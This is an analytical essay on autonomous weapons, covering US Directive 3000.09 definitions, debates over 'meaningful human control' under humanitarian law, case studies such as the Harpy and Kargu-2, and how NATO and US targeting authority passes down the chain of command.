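# Human control and the chain of command as limits on autonomous weapons in armed conflict

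## What autonomous weapons are and how an attack is decided

Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. They need not look like robots, and as the Turkish news outlet Anews points out, not all of them use artificial intelligence. A sensor and a preset list of target characteristics can be enough. Since 2014 governments have debated these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They still disagree on whether new binding rules are needed.

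Armies already restrain the use of force in several ways. Authority passes down a chain of command, in which each person answers to the one above. Engineers and lawyers examine a weapon before troops receive it, commanders set limits for each mission, and courts may try those who break the law. Most of these restraints depend on a person having chosen the target, or at least having known what it was. Autonomous weapons weaken this link between a person and the target, and much of the argument is about whether the other restraints can compensate, especially when fighting is fast and many weapons are in use.

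Even a small attack involves several decisions. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describe a typical drone strike in Ukraine. One person pilots the drone, another watches the feeds from sensors and electronic warfare equipment, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to attack. The strike takes three to six people for one drone and one target. Together they must find something, identify it, choose it as a target, approve the attack and steer the drone in, a sequence soldiers call the kill chain. Software can do much of this without making the weapon autonomous, because the definitions depend on who selects the target.

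### Three kinds of weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes in its *Defense Primer* (2026). The US military has its own definitions in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), generally known as the Directive. Its terms have spread into public debate, according to Noah Tan's July 2026 article in Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

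Under the Directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator is a person, and "engage" means attack. The weapon does not have to be lethal.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also selects its own targets, but it is designed to let an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. The Directive's glossary defines it as a subset of autonomous weapons, though summaries often present it as a milder, separate category, and the Congressional Research Service contrasts it with autonomous weapons proper. The classification matters because being able to stop a weapon does not mean the operator chose its target.

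A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. The weapon may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, provided the operator still decides which targets to attack. A specific target group could be one particular formation of enemy tanks. The glossary expressly excludes general classes, such as every tank of a certain model.

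A remotely piloted drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, since "remote" describes where the pilot sits. The pilot may choose every target, or the drone may carry software that makes it semi-autonomous or autonomous. The Directive's opening includes armed, remotely operated platforms in its policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions.

Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets but do not fire, are harder to classify under the Directive. It does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems, so it seems to exclude a separate planning tool. But it also lists pointing out targets to an operator among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so it can cover the same function when that function is part of a weapon.

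### In, on and out of the loop

People outside the Pentagon more often describe the cycle of sensing, choosing and firing as a loop. With a human "in the loop", the weapon attacks only targets a person has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects its own targets while a person monitors it and can stop it. With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets after activation without anyone intervening. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively.

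American policy does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The phrase appears in neither the provisions nor the glossary of the Directive, which requires that a weapon's design allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means that humans must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, but need not control it manually. A commander who sends an autonomous weapon into a bounded area for a fixed time could in principle meet that standard without seeing any of the targets. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that when the Pentagon issued the current text, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

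Officials have reinforced this belief. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That statement describes practice, which can change without any change to the Directive. The same Bloomberg story, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, revealed that the military had revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text treats the human in the loop as current practice and refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also describes an in-the-loop system as one where a human initiates actions. This is looser than requiring a human to choose the target, because someone who launches a weapon that then finds its own target has also initiated an action.

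### Hard cases

Once armed, a sea mine explodes when a passing ship sets off its sensor, without anyone choosing the ship. This seems to fit the wording of the definition of an autonomous weapon, unless "selecting" a target requires more than a triggered sensor. The Directive excludes mines without explanation, so the Pentagon does not have to decide whether they qualify.

A warship's close-in defence gun is its last protection against incoming missiles. In automatic mode, the gun fires without waiting for an order when radar detects a missile, though the crew can switch it off. This makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Directive exempts such weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, but only when they defend crewed vessels or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks and fire at materiel (equipment), not people.

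The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, which flies over an area, waits for a target and then strikes it. It has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s. Tan, in Just Security, calls it "arguably" autonomous. The Directive's glossary supports calling it autonomous with more confidence, because a crew that launches it against any enemy radar that switches on has chosen a class of targets rather than a specific target group. If the crew instead knew of one particular radar and timed the flight so that the seeker would probably detect nothing else, the launch would look much more like that of the "fire and forget" missiles that the Directive counts as semi-autonomous.

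Some drones can lock on to a target. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and if jamming cuts the radio link, the drone steers itself into the vehicle. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target in this way, according to Just Security. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target and the software only flies the drone to it. If the software loses the vehicle and locks on to a similar one nearby, nobody has selected the second vehicle. The Directive calls this an "unintended engagement" if the operator did not intend it, but if the designers built the drone to look for a substitute, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

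Some drones can operate as either autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. Anduril, an American arms maker, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final call on each target. Tan concludes in Just Security that autonomy depends on the choice to let a weapon act as well as on its technical capacity. The Directive's definitions fit that reading, though they overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, and semi-autonomous if its *intended* use is against targets an operator has selected, so the Altius might satisfy both. For purposes of approval, the intended use decides which definition applies, and examining the drone's hardware would not reveal that use.

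In the last case, software proposes a target and an officer approves it within seconds. If the software is a free-standing tool, it is a decision-support system. If it is part of a weapon, the weapon is semi-autonomous, because a person formally selected the target. Neither label depends on how long the officer looked or what the officer knew, although the Directive calls for displays that let operators make informed decisions. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members of Congress in September 2026, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She testified that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the recommendation (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). If she is right, the label "semi-autonomous" is a poor indicator of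 how much human thought went into a strike.

### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the Directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but in the middle of that month Military Times was still citing the 2023 text as the department's policy. No revised version had come to public notice by early December, though an unpublished one may exist.

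Tan argues in Just Security that the definitions only need clarifying. His best example is a swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The current text doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one. The commander selected a specific group, but the tanks are no longer together, and the software has to judge which ones belonged to it. Tan also wants the Pentagon to say how it would classify "agentic" AI, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, when it assists commanders.

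Bondar and Mande want a larger change. In a paper for CSIS, they argue that people still apply the definition to the drone or missile, even though targets are increasingly selected elsewhere, by software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike. They would extend the term "autonomous weapon system" to any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it sits in a munition or commands one from a server. If the definition covers only the munition, they say, the rules on testing and accountability do not reach the software that makes the lethal decision. They spend most of the paper urging the United States to build such software faster.

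The scope of their proposal is not quite clear. The formal definition keeps the words about human intervention, so it would exclude a program that needs an officer's approval for every proposal. But they also write that the Directive should cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which could include nearly every targeting tool an army owns. The narrower version is hard to argue with, because if a program assigns a drone to a target without a person's approval, it makes little sense to examine the drone and ignore the program. The Directive's present text may already cover such programs, depending on the meaning of "weapon system", which it leaves to a general military dictionary. Tan accepts in Just Security that autonomy may come to lie in a network of connected platforms more than in any one weapon. Neither proposal does much about the officer who has a few seconds to decide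 whether to press a button, because a wider definition brings more software under review without giving anyone longer to think.

### The law that every attack must satisfy

Humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies whichever category a weapon belongs to. Three of its rules matter most here.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones. A weapon that searches a road for army trucks must not strike a grain lorry just because it has the same outline.

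Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A single mortar in the yard of a crowded clinic is a military target, but destroying it with a large bomb would very likely break this rule.

Precautions are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. If a command post beside a market will still be there after the market closes, they should wait until then to attack.

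The mortar and the market require judgement about a particular place at a particular moment. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews notes. The user must therefore judge beforehand every attack the weapon might carry out while it is active. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes this law, warns that compliance is harder because the weapons' effects are difficult to predict and limit. The US government argued in a 2018 paper that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians, according to the Congressional Research Service. Both may be right, depending on the weapon and where it is used. The Red Cross's concerns apply much more to a munition that searches for trucks near a town than to a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea.

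### What is known about autonomous attacks in war

Public evidence of actual autonomous attacks is limited, despite the volume of debate. Footage of a drone hitting a truck looks the same whether a pilot or a program picked the truck. Weapons capable of autonomous attacks, such as the Harpy, are well documented. Bondar and Mande report in a CSIS paper that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are routine in Ukraine, but a human can still choose the target when these are used. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, the drones could keep flying after losing their radio link, but operators still selected the targets by hand, according to Just Security.

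The most famous alleged case comes from Libya in 2020. A 2021 United Nations report described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. According to Just Security, the drones engaged these targets without a data connection to their operators, which led some analysts to call them fully autonomous. STM, the manufacturer, disputes that and says a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes in full. The missing connection does not prove autonomy, because a drone without a link may be choosing its own targets or finishing an attack on a target its pilot had already marked, as the Switchblade can. Only the first would be an autonomous attack, so Libya is best treated as a possible case that has not been publicly proved.

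More recently, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition, in February 2025. It can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator involved. Ukraine is a party to the war, so the claim needs more evidence, though it shouldn't be dismissed. Outside experts have not settled on a view. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest, but some pages later they write that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

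American officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its "AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets", according to NDTV's copy of the story. That statement does not cover an automatic gun that uses radar and no AI, which is still an autonomous weapon under the Directive.

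## What human control over a weapon means

Almost nobody argues for weapons outside human control, but people disagree about what a person must know and do before a weapon counts as being under it. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, a doctrine note on unmanned aircraft from his ministry had called it "only a small technical step" to let an aircraft fire based on its own sensors without a person's approval, and said this would be legal if the software properly assessed the rules of humanitarian law. The two statements are compatible if programming the mission counts as control.

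Article 36, a British campaign group that shares its name with the treaty article on legal reviews of new weapons, thought programming the mission was not enough for human control. Somebody always sets some parameters, so every weapon would meet that standard. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) proposed a stricter phrase, "meaningful human control", which governments and campaigners have argued about since.

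### The rival standards

Article 36 calls for meaningful human control over individual attacks. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason for targeting any specific object. A person must start the attack by a positive action, and those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may cover several objects, but Article 36 holds that control is no longer meaningful once a weapon carries out several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings.

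None of the other standards requires a reason for each specific object. An autonomous weapon can hardly meet this requirement, because the crew launches it before there is a specific object to consider. The word "individual" matters just as much, but people tend to leave it out. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, an early paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), pointed out that without the word, speakers might mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions, or attacks. A government could sincerely claim to control its weapon systems while knowing very little about most of the attacks they make.

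The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", sets no minimum of that kind. According to a 2018 US government paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, there is no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level" of judgment, and the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The US Department of Defense does attach engineering duties to the phrase, and Article 36's list has no equivalent. Testers must try the weapon against adversaries who adapt to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. The controls must be easy for trained operators to understand, and the armed services must certify that training. The standard is demanding for engineers and trainers but does not specify how much a commander must know about any one target.

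Britain and NATO sit somewhere between the two. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, compares the allies' wording. A British defence publication of November 2024 requires "appropriate human oversight", while the Ministry of Defence's wider policy speaks of "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain has therefore adopted the campaigners' phrase but, much like the United States, makes the amount of control depend on context. "Oversight" is arguably the weakest of these terms, since a person can oversee a process without deciding anything in it. NATO's principles for military AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and add that "clear human responsibility shall apply". The first phrase nearly repeats one of the Pentagon's AI principles. NATO's wording does not specify what the responsible person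 must find out before firing.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses mainly on limiting the weapon. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that none of the other formulas contains. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, and the second would confine the rest to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military in themselves, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning is a lawful target only until it returns to its normal route, and a weapon searching for that bus may not detect the change. A tank is much less likely to become civilian while the weapon is in flight. In a separate submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC accepted that a treaty might not name "human control" as a requirement, provided that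 the principle guides how states draft and interpret the rest of the treaty.

Diplomats have tried to merge these approaches. The *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from a group of governmental experts, used "context-appropriate human judgement and control". By September 2026 delegates were discussing "control and human judgment" instead. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece said it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" tied to both nouns. If "control" stands alone, someone can later argue that software may supply it.

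### Two accounts of what control consists of

None of these formulas fully explains what makes control real. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to work this out from weapons that armies already use. (Horowitz later became the Pentagon official who explained the Directive to reporters.) They start with a case where control is plainly missing. A person in a room presses a button whenever a light comes on, and each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences.

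Then they consider a fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and a computer guides the missile in. Yet hardly anyone would say the pilot lacks control. The difference, they argue, is that the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether this shot is lawful. From such cases they draw three components:

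- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

No single person needs to know everything about an attack. A pilot may rely on the lawyers and planners who chose a fixed target, and each person is then responsible for their own part.

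In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) borrow a theory from the philosophy of free will. The theory, by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, holds that people are responsible for an action if the mechanism behind it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in danger outside and knows he should help, but cannot make himself leave the house, does not meet the first requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the mechanism through which soldiers and officers act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

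They call one condition *tracking*, which requires the whole system of people and machines to be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". The test is whether the system would have behaved differently if the facts had been different, for example whether it would have detected children at the target and changed its behavior because of them. A system can produce good results and still fail this test. They cite a program that seemed to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies perfectly, but was actually detecting snow in the background and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

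*Tracing* requires that at least one person among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system be able to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This person need not be present when the effects occur. A drunk driver may be in no state to make decisions at the moment of the crash, but we trace his responsibility back to when he chose to drink.

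### A munition, an airport and the wrong radar

Suppose a crew releases a loitering munition over a stretch of coast to destroy the enemy's air defence radars. It dives on any radar whose signal matches its stored profile. After forty minutes, a radar that guides airliners into a small civil airport switches on. Its signal is close enough to the profile that the munition attacks, destroying the radar and killing a technician.

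For Horowitz and Scharre, whether humans had control over the strike depends on what happened before launch. If the planners had a list of civil radars on that coast and routed the flight around them, and the crew knew from reliable tests how often the seeker confuses civil and military radars, then they had control and the strike was an accident, as when a shell lands in the wrong field. If nobody looked up the airport, the crew lacked the information to ensure that the launch was lawful. If the manufacturer tested the seeker only against military radars in an empty desert, the testing was also inadequate, and it undermined the crew's judgement by giving them a false picture of their weapon.

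Tracking concerns whether the munition responds to the crew's reasons for attacking. The crew wanted to destroy these radars because they served the enemy's air defence. The munition would attack a civil radar in exactly the same way, because it responds to the signal rather than to that reason. The husky in the snow illustrates the same problem. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept a reasonable threshold of reliability rather than requiring a perfect seeker. They also take the surroundings into account, so a self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still be under control if it has a lane to itself. Similarly, a crew could send a crude munition only where no civil radar operates, which is the reasoning behind limits on area, time and target.

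Tracing can fail even when everyone has acted in good faith. The engineers know that their seeker confuses civil and military signals, but they assume that officers will decide where it is safe to use. The officers accept that the decision is theirs, but they overestimate the seeker. As a result, nobody both understands the weapon and feels responsible for its use. A regulation naming the officer as responsible would give the public somebody to blame, but it would not restore control, because the officer still wouldn't understand the weapon.

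In the worst version of this case, the commander knows about the airport and knows that the seeker cannot tell the difference, but launches anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case much like this and conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it serves the commander's reasons, however bad, and the commander is clearly to blame. Horowitz and Scharre's components don't clearly rule out such a launch either. A weapon can be fully under human control and still be used to commit a war crime, so a control standard can only supplement humanitarian law.

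The two accounts treat events after launch differently. Suppose the airport's radar was a mobile set that arrived when the munition was already in the air. The crew had good information and a well-tested weapon, so Horowitz and Scharre would probably find control. They reject a requirement that a commander be able to call off an attack, since nobody could ever call back a thrown rock. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics and campaigners, had proposed that requirement in 2014, along with full awareness of the target area. The launch would meet neither requirement. The munition would also fail the tracking test, unless such surprises are rare enough to stay within the threshold.

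Horowitz and Scharre have the stronger argument about shells and rocks, but it gets weaker the longer a weapon flies. A shell lands soon after the crew fires it. When a weapon has been flying over a coast for forty minutes, what the crew knew at launch may no longer be true.

The ICRC's rule about military objectives by nature would not have prevented the strike, because military radars are on its list of acceptable targets. The rule deals with objects that change their status, but the seeker misidentified one kind of object as another. The ICRC would have to rely instead on its more general demand that nobody use a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

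### Does the law already require control?

Many supporters of control say that it follows from rules states have already accepted. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Humanitarian law binds people. Machines cannot obey it or break it.
2. Distinction, proportionality and precautions call for judgements about particular targets in particular circumstances.
3. Nobody can make those judgements without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit, where and when.
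4. Users of an autonomous weapon may lack that information when they release it.
5. So they may release it only if they have enough control over the weapon and its surroundings to make up for what they don't know.

The ICRC's case rests mainly on the second premise. In 2019 it told the CCW's expert group that autonomous weapons take away combatants' ability to make the "context-specific judgments" that the law requires. Article 36 goes further, arguing that the law itself would change character if machines made these judgements. It reasons that nobody can say exactly where civilian harm becomes excessive, so each commander has to make a moral judgement, and the law develops as people argue over those judgements. It adds that rules have force because people who could break them choose to comply. This argument seems right for a war in which software makes most of the decisions. It is less convincing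 for a single munition sent after radars, because the officer who launches it can still choose whether to obey the law.

Artillery is a counterexample to the argument. Gun crews rarely know who is standing where the shell will fall, and Horowitz and Scharre observe that armies have attacked without a perfect view of the target since at least the invention of the catapult. If such uncertainty made an attack unlawful, most past warfare would have been unlawful too.

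The reply is that gunners are uncertain about something narrower. They know which spot they are firing at and roughly when the shell will arrive, and someone can check that spot beforehand. With the munition over the coast, the software picks the spot. Horowitz and Scharre concede that autonomy arguably adds a new danger, since a faulty weapon could attack a large number of wrong targets. But a munition confined to one bare ridge for ten minutes is about as predictable as a shell, so the argument gives no reason to forbid it. The premises support a duty to foresee the weapon's effects, but they don't show that a person must approve every target.

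The advocacy group Article 36 acknowledged in 2013 that existing rules do not explicitly require meaningful human control over each attack, which was one of its reasons for wanting a treaty. The United States says that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" is a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The expert group's chair later moved the phrase from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. But the group's 2023 report, which the ICRC often quotes, said that control "is needed to uphold compliance with international law". These positions are compatible because existing law requires results that an army usually cannot achieve without control, but has no separate rule that a human must control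 each attack.

### Does human dignity require it?

According to the argument from dignity, killing someone, even lawfully, is so grave that whoever decides to do it should be able to understand what taking a life means. A machine that compares sensor readings with a profile cannot understand this. If the machine picks the victim, nobody capable of understanding the decision has decided that this particular person should die. The victim therefore suffers a wrong in addition to death, even if he was a lawful target and the machine worked perfectly.

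Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven list this among the main objections to autonomous weapons, and mention that the Holy See supports it. Campaigners connect it to law through the Martens Clause, a provision of the Hague Conventions that invokes the principle of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. L'Osservatorio's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, which summarises the ICRC's discussions, names loss of dignity as a central objection, along with loss of human agency and erosion of moral responsibility.

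A machine might, however, make fewer mistakes than a soldier. Frightened troops bursting into a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a fighter from a civilian. If a machine would kill fewer civilians in that room, then insisting on a human for the sake of dignity would mean more civilian deaths, and the people killed might not have agreed that dignity mattered more than their lives.

One answer is to accept the greater harm, since the argument never depended on error rates. That is consistent but hard to defend to the victims' families. The ICRC instead disputes the facts, saying in its August 2026 paper that it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons used against people would not carry a significant risk of violations, because people get wounded and surrender as well as fight. Others question the comparison between a soldier alone and a machine alone, because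 an army can use the two together. Australian researchers have proposed "minimally-just autonomy", in which a weapon learns to recognise protected objects and signs of surrender and to avoid attacking them, as The Cove describes. Such software could improve a soldier's accuracy while the soldier still chooses what to attack. This third reply is the best, though it works only when the soldier has time to take part.

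Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument than for the legal one. A shell kills people whom nobody picked out. If that is compatible with their dignity, it is hard to see why selection by a machine is worse than no selection. Defenders of the argument can say that the gunner decided the place was worth attacking, whoever was in it, but an officer who sends an autonomous munition over a bounded area has made a rather similar decision.

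The dignity argument also applies mainly to weapons that target people, and has little bearing on a gun that shoots down missiles. Even the technician at the airport died because of his radar's emissions, and the munition never selected him as a person. Dignity therefore gives some support to the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people, but much less to a general requirement of human control. The ICRC's August paper defends that ban on grounds of legal risk, misuse and proliferation, without mentioning dignity.

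### Can a vague standard bind anyone?

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that meaningful human control could become an "empty platitude", a phrase that seems to settle the matter even though people mean different things by it. The United States raised a similar objection in 2025, telling the expert group that states interpret such terms differently and that combining them leaves even more room for interpretation. Supporters of the concept concede much of this. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini write that international consensus extends only to the principle that humans must keep responsibility for lethal force.

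Events in 2026 partly supported the critics. The expert group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's later remarks to diplomats. But Turkey had said, according to another UN transcript, that it did not take the references to control and human judgment to create any new legal standard or to require constant direct control of a weapon. Leaving room for such interpretations can win a text more support, but it commits governments to less.

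The complaint that "meaningful" is too vague seems inconsistent with the American alternative, "appropriate," which US officials defend because it is flexible. Humanitarian law has also long relied on a similarly loose word, "excessive," in the rule on proportionality. But lawyers and commanders have had decades to work out what "excessive" means in practice, and they have given "meaningful" much less attention.

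A better reply is to specify what the phrase requires. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) start from three reasons for wanting control, which are compliance with the law, accountability and dignity, and ask what a human must do to serve each. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, proposes to judge any weapon by time, geography and discernment. Human Rights Watch welcomed two measures in the 2026 draft that an inspector could check: assurance that only a human can change the weapon's target and mission parameters, and a way to deactivate it. The United States has also asked for specific measures, although it objects to the slogan. The philosophical account needs to be made specific too, because *Meaningful human control* (2021) found that nobody had yet turned tracking and tracing into general properties that engineers could build into a system.

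The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide on a target proposed by an ally's software. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" Australia has not chosen between the formulas in its published doctrine. In practice, according to the article, its commanders in a coalition work to whichever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool.

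## How authority to attack passes down a chain of command

By the time a proposed target reaches a commander with ninety seconds to decide, other people have made most of the decisions behind it. Politicians have chosen the aims of the war, a senior officer has ranked the kinds of target worth attacking, and analysts and lawyers should have reviewed the target. The chain of command connects these people. NSPM-11, the memorandum President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, defines it as a "properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control in pursuit of a lawful aim.

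Because the definition refers to individuals, a weapon cannot be a link in the chain, however capable its software. But it can take over work that people in the chain used to do, much more at some steps of an attack than at others.

### From objective to strike

American and NATO forces plan attacks in a cycle of six phases. The last public edition of the American doctrine is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018). The Pentagon has revised it twice since, in 2024 and 2026, without publishing the new text. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, by Merel Ekelhof (2018), describes NATO's version, which is much the same. Ekelhof is a legal researcher who spoke with more than fifty military practitioners, and the Dutch defence and foreign ministries commissioned her research.

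Suppose the enemy has a mobile anti-aircraft missile launcher somewhere in a valley with several villages, and an air force wants to destroy it with a piloted aircraft.

Political leaders make the first decisions. In a NATO campaign, the North Atlantic Council, which represents the member governments, decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or military stores. In an American campaign, the President and the Secretary of Defense give strategic guidance. A joint force commander, who leads all the land, sea and air forces in the operation, turns this guidance into military objectives, sets priorities and decides which approvals to delegate. For the valley, the objective might be to let friendly aircraft fly over it safely.

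Analysts then look for targets that serve the objective. They study the air defences as one system of radars, launchers, command posts, fuel and crews, because the launcher may matter less than the radar that guides it. This analysis can take many months, according to Ekelhof. If the launcher still looks worth attacking, the staff open a file on it. Intelligence agencies may vet the launcher, checking that it is what the analysts think it is. The staff then validate it as a target by asking whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with humanitarian law and the rules of engagement.

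Ekelhof thinks it is important to vet every target before anyone nominates it for attack, but American doctrine makes vetting optional. Vetting every target would overload the agencies that do it, so a commander asks for it when there is a high risk of mistaken identity or when civilians may be using the same object. The agencies' answer doesn't bind the commander.

Validated targets go on a list, some with restrictions such as a ban on cluster munitions. A separate no-strike list holds hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places protected by law or by the rules of engagement. It covers only places someone has entered, so the staff have to keep it current. In the valley, they put two schools and a clinic on the no-strike list and add a restriction that nobody may attack the launcher inside a village without asking headquarters.

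Planners next match a weapon to the target. A larger bomb is more likely to destroy the launcher but endangers more people nearby. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the incidental harm to civilians and their property, that each option would cause. The commander needs this estimate to judge proportionality, but according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, nobody should decide on a strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

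A military lawyer reviews and advises on the choice of target and the forces assigned to it, but the joint force commander decides whether to approve the attack. The commander hears from lawyers, intelligence officers and representatives of each service at a targeting board, then approves the target, rejects it or suspends it until better intelligence arrives.

Execution has its own cycle, in which the force finds the launcher, fixes its position, tracks it, decides how to attack, attacks and assesses the result. When a surveillance drone spots the launcher on a farm road, the staff confirm that it is the launcher, check the restrictions again and estimate the civilian harm an attack there could cause. They then ask whoever holds engagement authority for a decision. Identification continues during the attack, so a pilot who sees a bus pull up beside the launcher can hold fire and report it.

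After an attack, analysts assess the damage and may recommend another. Ekelhof points out that harm to civilians isn't always visible from the air, so analysts may need someone to inspect the site on the ground.

### Planned targets and targets that appear

In American doctrine, the launcher is an on-call target. Planners know it exists and have prepared an attack but have not set a time. They can schedule an attack on a bridge because it will still be there. "Dynamic" targeting covers targets that nobody chose for the current cycle, including some that nobody knew about, and it usually happens within the current 24 hours. The legal requirements are the same, but the staff may know less about the target when they attack.

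According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, American forces in Afghanistan in September 2003 had been tracking a target in the Sami Ghar mountains and had used radio broadcasts to tell friendly civilians to stay out of the area. One night, intelligence located the target outside a remote village. The staff assessed the likely collateral damage, and a gunship crew identified the target, received clearance and fired, killing eight fighters. The same evening, a drone spotted about 25 more leaving down a narrow valley, and the staff used the sighting to plan further attacks.

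In a large war, more attacks would probably be dynamic. Ekelhof reports that NATO countries learned in the Balkans, in Libya and against Islamic State how easily they could run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. After that, forces mostly react to targets as they appear. Her account mainly covers planned strikes and leaves out self-defence, where a ship's gun may have only seconds to stop a missile and no board meets first.

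### Who may approve an attack

Rules of engagement give engagement authority to some levels of command and withhold it from others. They can forbid an attack outright, allow it on conditions, or require the officer on the spot to ask a superior.

American doctrine requires higher-level approval for attacks on what it calls sensitive targets, those where an attack would probably cause heavy collateral damage, release toxic substances, or provoke a diplomatic or public reaction. Regional commanders normally set the criteria in their plans and rules of engagement, and a target that meets them is referred to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Restricted targets are handled similarly at a lower level, since only the headquarters that imposed a restriction can lift it.

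Authority to attack passes to lower levels of command for time-sensitive targets, which threaten friendly forces or will soon be gone. Only the joint force commander may designate a target as time-sensitive, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving the power to plan and carry out the attack to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the crews. They also want commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance, so that an officer at the scene already knows how much risk is acceptable.

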